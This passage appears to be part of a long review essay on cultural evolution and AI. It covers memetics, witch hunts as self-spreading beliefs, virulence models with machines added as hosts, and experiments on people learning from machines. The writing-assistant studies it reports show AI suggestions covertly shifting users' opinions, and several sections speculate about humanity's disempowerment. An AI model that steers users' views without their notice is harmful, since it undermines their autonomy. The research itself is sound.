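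She then asked whether the same thing could happen again with machines as the copiers. She first proposed this in a 2008 lecture, according to her web page *Tremes*, and set out the full argument in *Temes* (Blackmore, 2010). A printing press copies books, but people write them and decide which ones to print. Networked computers were starting to do all three. They stored and copied information almost perfectly, programs recombined old texts into new ones, and search engines selected what to show. She used the word temes, short for technological memes, for information that machines copy, vary and select. She expected temes to consume more and more energy and people to matter less and less.

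This anticipated much of the replacement version by about fifteen years. But Blackmore wrote that people still did most of the varying and selecting, and that machines still needed people to run the power stations. When a reader praised search engines for helping him connect ideas, she replied that he was still the one who wanted the information. She thought the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched for information for their own purposes.

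She is less convincing about control. She told another reader that nobody can control a vast evolutionary process from the inside, but people have steered the evolution of wheat and dogs for thousands of years by choosing which ones to breed. In *The Next Replicator* (2015), she suggests that humanity might go the way of the mitochondrion, once a simple cell, which a larger cell absorbed long ago and now relies on for energy. She adds that both cells gained, so her comparison describes a loss of independence more than a loss of welfare, much like the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

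### Why memetics faded

Memetics had its own journal from 1997 to 2005. According to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020), it published 41 original studies and closed for lack of good submissions. Kate Distin, who wrote *The Selfish Meme* (2005), almost entirely avoided the word "meme" in her next book because she thought most people would not accept it. In 2019 Blackmore wondered whether memetics differed from ordinary cultural evolution theory, and wrote that if it didn't, she might as well give it up.

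Chvaja thinks memeticists spent too much effort on defining memes. Some located them in the brain, including one who identified them with patterns of connections between nerve cells, and others located them outside the head. He traces this to Dawkins's work on genes, which seemed to show that evolution requires distinct units for selection to act on. Dual-inheritance theorists didn't worry much about the units, and built and tested models of how cultural variants spread. They accepted that harmful variants could spread, whereas leading memeticists made this their central claim without collecting enough evidence. Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists use it, so he is explaining why memetics lost support, not judging whether it was wrong.

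Other critics objected that ideas are poor replicators because people change them in retelling. Gabora adds that genes carry instructions for building the body that will copy them, while a musical score can't produce another score. These objections are weaker for digital information. Computers can make a million identical copies of a file, and a computer virus contains the code for copying itself. But a chatbot usually composes new text when it answers a question, so it may change an idea as people do when they retell it.

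Premise 1 doesn't need memetics, because dual-inheritance models already show how harmful variants can spread. On the parasite view, selection can also gradually build variants that are good at spreading at their hosts' expense. In his *Comment on Boudry* (2018), Dennett treats memetics as a perspective for existing fields to use rather than a science of its own.

### Witch persecutions that benefited hardly anyone

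In *Parasites of the Mind* (2018), the philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis defend a limited version of the parasite view. They begin with a challenge they name after the philosopher Ruth Millikan: how could something that people make and pass on acquire a purpose that conflicts with theirs? They don't regard every maladaptive variant as a parasite. Couples who choose to have one child, for example, do so for their own reasons. Boudry and Hofhuis look for parasites among systems of false belief that spread regardless of the believers' interests.

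Their main example is the persecution of witches in Europe, where tens of thousands of people died between 1430 and 1750. Fear of harmful magic was much older. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, describe how several other beliefs joined it from the fifteenth century onwards, each helping to keep the trials going. People believed that witches met at night in gatherings called sabbats, so every witch must know others. They also believed that witches could fly, so accomplices might live in distant towns. Because witchcraft was an exceptional crime, courts could ignore the usual limits on torture, and torture produced confessions and more names.

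Scholars have long looked for whoever designed such an effective system. Hofhuis and Boudry report that many experts now reject four suggested culprits as general explanations: the clergy, the rich, men who wanted to keep women in their place, and officials who wanted the victims' property. Witch trials were expensive, and the persecutors rarely got the property. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women were often among the accusers. The documents suggest that the persecutors really were afraid of witches.

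Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, did try to spread witch-hunting on purpose, publishing the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487. But he mentioned the sabbat only in passing, although belief in it would probably have helped him most. A long lull in the trials followed.

Hofhuis and Boudry argue that selection made witchcraft beliefs look designed. Around 1590, trials in and around the German city of Trier grew far larger than any before. Inquisitors had usually been satisfied when a suspect named up to 20 accomplices, but one suspect in Trier named 60. Hundreds of people burned at the stake, including the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. News sheets and sermons spread the story across Europe, and a bishop who had taken part wrote a manual that became a standard reference. Bamberg, Würzburg and other cities later held similar hunts. In the province of Holland,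 by contrast, people who believed in the sabbat at all imagined a modest dance with a few witches, and hunts there seldom led to more than a few executions. The versions of the belief that happened to cause the largest hunts therefore received the most publicity.

They also consider two other explanations. Random drift is unlikely to have combined so many beliefs that worked so well together. Competition between communities would have favoured towns that gained from hunting witches, but large hunts damaged the towns that held them and seldom happened twice in the same place.

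The case is good evidence for premise 1, and the proposed mechanism is plausible, but it remains a historical reconstruction. Hofhuis and Boudry don't test across a large sample of towns whether news of bigger sabbats led to bigger hunts. The philosopher Mary Midgley had argued that memes explain nothing about the persecutions and that historians must study what people feared and intended. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that fear was essential, and content bias towards frightening news, together with the printing press, could account for much of the pattern without selfish memes. Their account still helps explain why the beliefs became more dangerous over time. Each large hunt influenced what people in the next town believed, even if nobody wanted the hunts to grow.

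After the worst witch hunts of the early seventeenth century, more people criticised how courts conducted the trials, and from the 1630s hunts tended to be smaller. Hofhuis and Boudry compare this change both to a virus evolving into a milder form and to a population becoming immune. Their evidence fits immunity better, because people saw what had happened and turned against the methods that had caused it, as the authorities in Trier did within a few decades.

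### The virulence trade-off

In theories of disease, virulence usually means the rate at which a pathogen kills its hosts. For much of the twentieth century, many biologists expected it to fall towards zero, because a dead host no longer spreads the infection. Roy Anderson and Robert May challenged this view in 1982. Kun, Hubai and colleagues explain in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (2023) that a pathogen must multiply inside its host to spread, and that this damages the host. A strain that multiplies faster infects more people each day but has fewer days to do so, because its host dies sooner.

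A simple formula expresses the trade-off:

R = B / (m + a).

R is the number of new hosts that one host produces. B is transmission, the number of new hosts it produces per year while it carries the pathogen. The pathogen removes hosts at rate a, and hosts drop out for other reasons at rate m, so the average host carries the pathogen for 1/(m + a) years. For an idea, m would include people who die of something else, lose interest or change their minds.

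The result depends on how transmission rises with virulence. If B were proportional to a, more virulence would always increase spread. Diminishing returns limit how much virulence helps. Suppose B = k√a, where k is a constant. Quadrupling a then only doubles transmission. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives m + a = 2a, so spread is greatest at a = m.

Suppose hosts drop out for other reasons at a rate of 0.1 a year. The variant that spreads best also removes them at a rate of 0.1. If a variant removes hosts four times as fast, each host transmits twice as much per year but for only 40 per cent as long, so the variant spreads 80 per cent as well. One that removes hosts a quarter as fast also spreads 80 per cent as well, because its hosts transmit half as much per year for 1.6 times as long. Selection therefore favours a moderate amount of harm. That amount rises with the rate at which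 hosts drop out for other reasons, because killing people who would soon have dropped the idea anyway prevents less transmission.

A more harmful variant can have an advantage while it is still spreading through a new population. Lievens, Perreau and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposing parasite fitness reveals the basis of specialization*, note that success in an epidemic depends on how fast the number of infections grows. In this model, that growth rate is B − m − a. If R is 2 at a = m, growth is fastest when the variant removes hosts at four times the rate m. A variant could therefore do a lot of damage in its early years even if a milder one would replace it later.

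The evidence for the trade-off is weaker than its fame suggests. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, call direct demonstrations surprisingly uncommon. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which transmission rose with virulence roughly as the theory predicts, but the result rested on nine studies and wasn't statistically significant. The best-known example is myxomatosis, a viral disease that is mild in its original host, a Brazilian rabbit. When Australians used it to control European rabbits, it killed nearly all those it infected. Its average lethality later declined, although very deadly strains still circulate. HIV became less virulent in Uganda and more virulent in the United States and the Netherlands, while studies in Switzerland found no change.

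Kulveit illustrates the trade-off with two other diseases, saying that COVID-19 spread well partly because it didn't kill everyone and that Ebola spreads poorly because it kills too many hosts too quickly. Neither fits the model neatly because, as Kun and colleagues point out, deaths from COVID-19 don't shorten patients' infectious period, and people can catch Ebola from corpses. Timing matters for culture too, since a custom can outlast the people it kills, as the Fore funerals did.

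The model also leaves out harm that doesn't remove hosts. Cressler and colleagues explain that most models ignore lower host fertility because it usually makes no difference to a parasite's spread. Likewise, if an idea only makes people poor or miserable, that harm usually makes no difference to the idea's spread.

### When a parasite has two hosts

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit argues that the limit on harm fails when a pathogen moves to a new species. If it spreads mainly among one species and only occasionally infects another, deaths in the second species hardly affect its spread, so nothing keeps it mild there. If ideas came to spread mainly among AIs, people would be like the second species, and the ideas could be "arbitrarily bad" for them.

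Most parasites infect several species, but *Multispecies interactions and the community context of the evolution of virulence* notes a lack of theory about how this affects virulence. Existing theory partly supports Kulveit. According to *The ghost of hosts past*, a parasite that can't adjust its virulence to each host species should evolve a compromise level, weighted by how much each species contributes to transmission. A species that contributes almost nothing has almost no influence on the result.

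Lievens and colleagues studied two gut parasites of brine shrimp in a salt marsh in southern France, where two species of shrimp swallow spores from the same water. They exposed about 660 shrimp to the parasites and followed them for two months, recording deaths, growth, offspring and the spores they released. Each parasite did well in one species and poorly in the other. In the less suitable species, one parasite did more damage than was best for its own spread, while the other did less. Infecting a less suitable host therefore doesn't reliably lead to extreme harm.

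Marek's disease of chickens is a more worrying case. Kun and colleagues describe how a vaccine protected birds from symptoms but didn't stop them spreading the virus. Strains that would have killed unvaccinated birds too quickly to spread could now spread through vaccinated ones, and the virus became deadlier to unvaccinated birds. An AI system that passed on a harmful idea without being harmed by it would resemble a vaccinated chicken. But the virus's evolution probably also depended on a link between deadliness and spread. Strains that multiply faster tend to release more virus, so the trait that killed unvaccinated birds helped the virus spread among vaccinated ones.

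### Adding machines to the formula

A small addition to the formula separates these possibilities. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for any real idea. Let M be the number of new hosts a variant gains through machines. Machines don't die of ideas, so suppose that M is the same whatever the value of a, and that the two contributions simply add:

R = k√a / (m + a) + M.

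Adding them is reasonable if people and machines take their ideas from a common pool, as the two species of shrimp take spores from the same water. If people and machines each copied only their own kind, separate versions would evolve in each group, and the limit among people would remain.

Because M doesn't depend on a, total spread is still greatest at a = m. Machines make harm matter less to a variant's spread, but they don't make a more harmful variant the best one. The table compares a moderate variant, with a = m, with a harsher one that removes people four times as fast. Both start equally common, and each round is one generation of copying.

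| Share of the moderate variant's spread that comes through people | How much less the harsher variant spreads | Rounds until the moderate variant makes up 90% | Extra spread among machines that would cancel the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10 | Not applicable |
| 50% | 10% | 21 | 20% |
| 10% | 2% | 109 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.2% | About 1,100 | 0.2% |
| 0% | No difference | Never | Any gain puts it ahead |

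As the share of a meme's spread that comes through people falls, selection for moderation weakens proportionally, disappearing only when that share reaches zero. It could stop mattering before then, because random drift can easily outweigh a difference of 0.2 per cent.

This supports the reader who objected that ideas which no longer need people should have no tendency to help or harm them. When M is fixed, nothing favours variants that harm people. A variant could still become very bad for people, but only by chance or as a side effect of something else.

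The last column of the table shows when selection would favour harm. The harsher variant needs some advantage among machines, but where people account for only 1 per cent of the spread, an advantage of just over 0.2 per cent is enough. Marek's disease seems to have met this condition. Kulveit doesn't explain, in the argument about changing hosts, why ideas would meet it too.

### Variants that live on people's resources

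Kulveit replies to this problem in the same essay. He expects successful variants to persuade people to put resources into spreading them through AI systems, and he thinks this is a more likely danger than mass self-destruction. The money, electricity and computing power would increase M, and people would be worse off for having given them up. This argument is stronger than the one about changing hosts because it explains how harming people could help a variant spread.

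An idea can attract people's money and labor without superhuman persuasion. When a reader suggested otherwise, Kulveit mentioned William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. MacAskill isn't superhumanly persuasive, but his ideas have led many people to give away money or change careers. This kind of influence is ordinary, and it doesn't make an idea a parasite, since the donors may be glad they gave and the money may do a lot of good.

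Another reader pointed out that people can often see whether an idea harms those who adopt it. This is harder when everybody shares the belief or its effects are remote. For instance, the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors might attract a lot of money before anyone could point to a group it had ruined.

But a variant that relies on donations loses its income if it bankrupts its donors too quickly. The machine term then has a trade-off much like the original one, and moderate demands raise more in the long run than extreme ones. People would matter as a source of income even if the variant no longer needed them to believe or repeat it. That protection would fail if machines could earn or take what they needed without people, or if new donors always replaced the ruined ones.

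### Whether the argument proves too much

One reader applied Kulveit's reasoning to the Xhosa, who have survived even though most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa hosts. By that reasoning, the world's culture should have become incompatible with Xhosa survival.

A small people makes up a tiny share of the world's hosts, so selection hardly protects it from ideas that other people hold. This fits the history of colonialism, in which beliefs about race and empire spread among Europeans while the Xhosa lost their land. But the Xhosa survived without that protection. They resisted, some outsiders objected to their treatment, and colonists wanted their labour. Losing one safeguard is therefore not enough to predict ruin, although machines might also remove another, the demand for labour.

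Someone else asked why social media hasn't already had catastrophic results, since it can spread an idea whether or not the people who believe it are sane or healthy. Social media is a poor test of this argument because its users still host the ideas. It is more relevant to the version of the argument about acceleration.

Another objection is that the ideas that spread best among language models would probably exploit quirks of the models, and might look like nonsense to people. If so, machine culture would evolve without manipulating people. This seems plausible where people control little that would help an idea spread, but less so while they pay for the computers, because ideas that influence how they spend their money would have an advantage.

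For now, machines also depend on people to build them, repair them and keep the electricity on, so M can't be independent of human survival. This dependence probably offers less protection than it seems to. If one idea drove some engineers out of jobs where they were needed, and power cuts followed, the cuts would affect every idea on the network, including harmless ones, so the harmful idea would lose no ground to its rivals. Selection would favour less harmful ideas only if separate networks competed and those with the worst cultures failed. Such selection between groups would be slow, as it was among the clans of New Guinea.

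### What would make a machine a host

Ideas could survive outside living people long before computers existed. A book can preserve a belief for centuries after its last follower has died, much as some parasites survive as spores in soil. In biology, the Curse of the Pharaoh is the theory that such durability allows parasites to become deadlier. The name refers to Lord Carnarvon, who died after entering Tutankhamun's tomb.

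Cressler and colleagues conclude that models support the theory under most conditions, but that the evidence is mixed. Among 16 pathogens of the human respiratory tract, those that survived longer outside the body killed a larger share of patients, but among 16 viruses that infect bacteria, the more virulent ones survived less well. Writing may therefore have already weakened the limit on harmful ideas somewhat, though an idea in a book doesn't spread further until somebody reads it.

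A recommender system is more active than a book, but it is still closer to a mosquito than a host. Mosquitoes carry the myxomatosis virus between rabbits, but the virus doesn't multiply inside them. Similarly, a recommender system can carry a conspiracy theory to a million people without learning it or composing new versions of it.

To be a full host, a machine would need to meet three conditions:

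- Retention: it keeps the variant after the exchange in which it acquired it, whether in a stored memory or in the model itself.
- Onward transmission: it passes the variant to other machines or to people, who can pass it on in turn.
- Variation that affects spread: the variant exists in different versions, and the differences influence which ones machines keep and pass on.

A machine can meet some of these conditions without the others. A backup server keeps and copies files, but if it treats them all alike, no version gains an advantage. A chatbot may produce a catchier version of a rumour and then lose it when the conversation ends.

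Even when machines meet all three conditions, people may still be part of the chain. Kulveit describes a Reddit joke about putting glue in pizza sauce, which Google's AI repeated as advice. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AIs later cited her article when they recommended glue. The joke passed through machines twice, but its spread also depended on the person who wrote it and the journalist who reported on it. To estimate the human share in the table, researchers would have to find out how far such a variant could spread if nobody wrote about it, shared it or asked for it.

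## What people learn from machines and keep

For a machine's output to enter human culture, people have to learn it, keep using it when the machine is no longer there, and pass it on to others. The journalist who tried glue in her pizza sauce, for example, presumably didn't keep using it. Researchers have studied this part of premise 3 with experiments and records of what people do and say.

Machine culture, as Brinkmann and colleagues define it, also includes things that people see once and forget. They give examples of variation, transmission and selection. The image generator DALL·E added to variation when it generated a design for an avocado-shaped armchair. Language models affect transmission when people use them to help revive nearly extinct languages. Twitter's "who to follow" feature influenced selection by favouring accounts that were already the most popular, which changed whom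 users learned from.

The avocado armchair combines two things people already knew about. It is harder for a machine to find something people had overlooked, and harder still for people to learn it.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge of the board than tradition recommended at that stage. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have made the move one time in 10,000. The program had begun by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

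Human play changed soon afterwards. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research that used a similar program to rate professional players' decisions since 1950. The quality of those decisions hardly improved until 2016 and then rose suddenly. Some of the players' new moves differed both from earlier human play and from the moves AlphaGo had introduced, so the players seem to have built on the machine's discoveries rather than only copying them.

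Go is an especially favourable case for learning from machines because players want to win, every game has a clear result, and a program that beats the best humans is obviously worth studying. Professionals can also keep practising with these programs, so we can't tell from their games how much they would remember without the programs.

### An experiment in which the machine's influence faded

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues tested what happens when people see a machine's solution only once. They recruited 177 people to play a planning game. Each player saw a diagram of six points joined by arrows worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points, and had 15 seconds to choose a path of eight moves. In games like this, people tend to reject a path that begins with a large loss, even if larger gains follow. The researchers chose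 400 diagrams in which this habit lowered players' scores and 400 in which it raised them.

For each diagram, the researchers set up two chains of eight players, in which each player watched the previous player's path before choosing one. One chain was all people, and the other had an algorithm in second place. The researchers had adjusted the algorithm to play about as well as a person overall but to explore paths that began with losses, the opposite of people's habit. Players didn't know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm.

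The player immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The next player scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and later players had no advantage. On the diagrams where the human habit lowered scores, all-human chains gained about 31 points over eight players.

The algorithm's paths disappeared partly because players copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from them than from human paths that had earned the same score. This can't have been prejudice against machines, because the players didn't know which paths came from one. They also copied human paths less if these included large losses. The players had a content bias, meaning that what a path contained affected how much they copied it, and here it led them to copy less from paths that would have helped them.

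Brinkmann and colleagues also built a computer model of the chains. In the model, a single algorithm near the beginning made no difference to scores in the long run, but algorithms scattered throughout the chain could raise them permanently. Consulting a chatbot every day is more like the second case. People's behaviour might stay different for as long as they had the chatbot, even if they would return to their old habits without it.

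### An experiment in which it lasted

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) gave the machine's strategy a better chance. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026 under a different title, and a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), reports the same main results.

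The 1,155 participants each made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, seeing only the links from their current node. Each link was worth between −50 and 400 points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points, by collecting 200 ten times. Reaching the links worth 400 required taking at least three losses of 50. A player who took three of these losses and then collected 400 seven times would earn 2,650.

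The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations consisted only of people. In the others, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. The machines had learned by trial and error in about five minutes, long enough for 20,000 practice rounds. People in the first generation also had five minutes, but had time for only six rounds. The machines too settled on immediate rewards at first and found the better strategy later.

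Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. The learner watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them and then tried the same networks alone. Afterwards the learner played four new networks for the next generation to watch. Because these networks were new, learners had to grasp the general strategy instead of memorising a path. Learners knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

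Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy of accepting early losses, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine it lasted until the final generation. About 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine to learn from, although machines held only three of the eight places. By the last generation, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine.

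The strategy survived, but not every player had it. A population counted as having kept it if the top scorers in every generation earned more than 2,000 points. Only about 30 to 50 per cent of players in each generation mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach in writing. On average, players in the mixed populations scored 405 points more than those in the human-only populations in the first generation after the machines, and 229 more in the last. The second figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 72 to 407), so the advantage may have been fading or may have levelled off.

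The generations were also very short, with half of the participants finishing in under 14 minutes. The strategy therefore lasted for four brief sessions with different people after the machines were gone, and nobody had to remember it for a week or teach it to a child.

### Why it helped to see who was doing well

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can lastingly change human culture under three conditions: people would be unlikely to find it themselves, they can learn it and pass it on, and they can see that it works better. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not yet met the second condition. Scientists use its predictions but haven't learned to make equally good ones themselves.

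The researchers had to adjust their task until it met the conditions. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The result in nine of the 15 populations therefore shows that people can keep a machine's discovery, but not how often they would do so outside the laboratory.

A simulation tested conditions that couldn't easily be varied with people. Its agents could play at random, take immediate rewards or follow the best strategy, which earned average scores of 600, 1,400 and 2,200 respectively. Machine agents discovered strategies at 1,000 times the human rate. Adding them to the first generation made a lasting difference only if later agents copied the highest scorer they saw. If agents copied another agent at random, the machines' discovery was lost.

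A strategy that is hard to learn can still spread if newcomers copy the best player they see. Suppose that only the best of eight players has the strategy, and that anyone who copies her masters it with probability t. If eight newcomers each copy a player at random, one of them copies her on average, so the expected number who learn the strategy is t, and it dwindles unless learning is perfect. If each newcomer instead sees five of the eight players at random and copies the best, she is among the five with probability 5/8. On average, five newcomers then copy her and 5t of them learn the strategy. It tends to spread whenever t is greater than 0.2, even if almost four in five of the newcomers who copy her fail to learn it.

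This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, because players in 2022 couldn't choose whom to watch. Research on people alone fits this explanation. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, 3,450 people learned from one another how to sort numbers over 12 generations, and choosing whom to learn from preserved rare and exceptionally good methods. But the later machine experiment also had better machines, more of them, and more practice for each learner. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with human participants.

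### How "delve" entered conversation

People can tell that a strategy is useful when it earns them points, but most words have no such measurable advantage over their synonyms. "Delve", for example, means about the same as "explore". ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often, which gave researchers a chance to see whether people pick up something from a machine even when it is of no particular use to them.

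Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in speech. (They revised the study in July 2026 with data up to April of that year.) They studied speech because people can paste a chatbot's words into a text without learning them. They collected podcasts and used software to select unscripted conversations, which left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours. The software agreed with human judges about 90 per cent of the time, so the sample probably still includes some scripted talk.

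To find out which words ChatGPT favoured, the researchers asked several GPT models to improve texts by people and counted which words became more common. They then used the synthetic-control method to estimate how often people would have said those words without ChatGPT. For each favoured word, they took words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and weighted them so that their average popularity matched the favoured word's as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used that average after the release as the estimate. For example, if the estimate was that 10 episodes in 1,000 would contain "delve" and 14.4 did, its use was 44 per cent above the estimate.

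That was the actual rise in science and technology podcasts. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the estimate.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The science and technology figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 22 to 63 per cent. The figure for education could more easily be due to chance, and the rise in the general sample was weak. "Delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

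Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common and eight less common. Thirteen of the rises and two of the falls were unlikely to be noise. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT existed, the favoured words showed no such rise. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still unusually common when the data ended.

This is strong evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people talk, though it doesn't show how each speaker picked up the words. A podcast host might have got "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with its help, or from a guest who had picked it up from ChatGPT. The word would have come from a machine in every case, but in the last it would also have passed from one person to another.

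The researchers tested direct learning in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a game in which they identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

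According to Yakura and colleagues, people adopt one another's words to a similar extent in conversation, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have influenced its users more than a person would have. But a popular chatbot repeats its favourite words to millions of people rather than a few friends. The experiment lasted a single session, and the podcasts are the main reason to think the effect lasted longer.

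### Why "delve" fell out of use

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. Yakura and colleagues suggest two reasons. By then, journalists and social media users were pointing to the word as a sign of AI writing, so people who didn't want to sound like a chatbot may have avoided it. At about the same time, OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free, and when later GPT models edited text, they used "delve" less than people did.

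The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but two other findings suggest that avoidance was important. First, the use of "delve" fell well below its old level, whereas it should have drifted back towards that level if people had simply been hearing the word less from ChatGPT. Second, words that ChatGPT had disfavoured from the start didn't become rarer in speech, which suggests that people weren't just imitating the new models' lower use of "delve". In the general sample, the word had hardly risen, yet it ended up 35 per cent below the estimate, so many of the people who stopped saying it had probably not learned it from ChatGPT.

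"Meticulous" and "showcase" may have lasted because fewer people associate them with AI, or because newer models still use them often. Researchers could find out which by comparing words that the public had noticed but models still used often with words that models had stopped using often before anybody noticed.

The history of "delve" is mildly reassuring about premise 5, because people and developers both reacted within a couple of years. However, somebody had to notice the word first, and "delve" was easy to notice. People also seem to have objected because the word could make even someone who had always used it seem to be relying on a machine, not because it did any harm. The same reaction could remove a useful phrase as easily as a bad one, and it would not affect a harmful idea that nobody connected with AI.

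### Opinions from writing assistants

Word processors and email programs now offer to finish people's sentences, and their suggestions can express opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

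*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group received suggestions in favour of the tests as they typed, another read a list of the same arguments before starting, and a third had neither. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's view than those who wrote without help. Reading the list had less effect.

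About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet the shift appeared among them too. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with an opinionated assistant, offers a possible explanation. Its participants stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones on the screen. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still thought about it, and may have spent less time coming up with other ideas.

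The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see whether individuals had changed their views. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group didn't. Most thought that the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Telling people that the assistant was biased, whether beforehand or afterwards, made no difference.

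The warnings failed, which is a problem for the view that people are naturally vigilant. Mercier argues that listeners weigh a speaker's competence and interests, but these writers may not have felt that anyone was speaking to them, because the sentences appeared inside their own essays. On the other hand, the researchers chose the bias and made it consistent, and most participants had no particular reason to defend their opinions.

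Both studies asked for opinions soon after people had finished writing, and Dolan notes that it remains unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use. How long it lasts may depend on its cause, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't set out to identify. The shift might fade within hours if the assistant's arguments were merely fresh in people's minds, but it could last longer if people inferred their beliefs from reading their own essays.

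Some changes of opinion after talking to a machine do last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk to the language model GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But the chatbot openly argued that the theory was false and gave evidence, and people may remember an argument that answered their own reasons for longer than a suggestion they only half read.

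Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant studies, told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that it would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania to change the outcome of an election. That is plausible for a very close race, but applying it to writing assistants assumes that a shift in survey answers lasts until polling day and changes votes, which neither experiment measured.

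### What might keep a harmful variant out

People had the most protection when they were learning strategies. They could compare scores, and the researchers paid them according to those scores, so choosing the most successful player usually served their interests. They had no similar way to compare words, and they picked up the chatbot's vocabulary without noticing. The main check was that a word could get a reputation as a chatbot word, which later happened to "delve" but so far has not happened to "showcase". With opinions, even an explicit warning didn't help. The evidence that the change lasts is also weakest for opinions, since it covers only the minutes after people finished writing.

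None of these experiments introduced a harmful strategy through a machine and then followed it from person to person. The closest is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. But they didn't pass their judgements on to anyone else.

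The algorithm in the 2022 experiment couldn't do much harm, because it copied the previous player's path whenever its own would have scored less. The computer model had no such safeguard. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated diagrams where the algorithm's habit scored worse than the human one, scores dropped after the algorithm's turn and then recovered as human habits returned. They also mention an older experiment in which people posing as participants gave absurd estimates, which soon stopped influencing later participants.

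These results suggest that people would soon lose a harmful variant that went against their inclinations and reached them only once. They give less reason to expect the same of a variant that people already found appealing or that machines kept supplying.

Researchers could adapt the game with early losses to test this. They could show learners a score that counted only the first few moves, pay them for all ten, and include machines that earned high early scores but took large losses later. Learners who copied the player with the highest visible score would then spread a strategy that cost them money. The experiment would show how many generations passed before people noticed the difference in their pay, and whether they could persuade the next generation to ignore the visible score.

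## How content changes when machines pass it on and choose it

In the game with early losses, learners watched another player's moves and repeated them exactly. Most culture is copied less exactly, because people and chatbots usually put things in their own words. Each retelling may change very little, but if machines tend to change things differently than people do, culture that passes through machines many times could end up quite different.

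### Cultural attraction theory

The anthropologist Dan Sperber developed cultural attraction theory in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that people usually rebuild what they hear from the parts they noticed, filling the gaps with what they already know, rather than copying it. He imagined a careless storyteller who says that Little Red Riding Hood was rescued from the wolf's belly but forgets to mention her grandmother. Many listeners would put the grandmother back when they retold the story. The complete version is a cultural attractor, a form that variants tend to move towards as one person after another reconstructs them.

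Jansson contrasts this theory with memetics and Boyd and Richerson's approach, both of which emphasise selection. With attraction, a variant can become common because people keep turning other variants into it, even if nobody prefers it. In *How Darwinian Is Cultural Evolution?* (2014), Nicolas Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips and Sperber proposed treating selection as one form of attraction among several.

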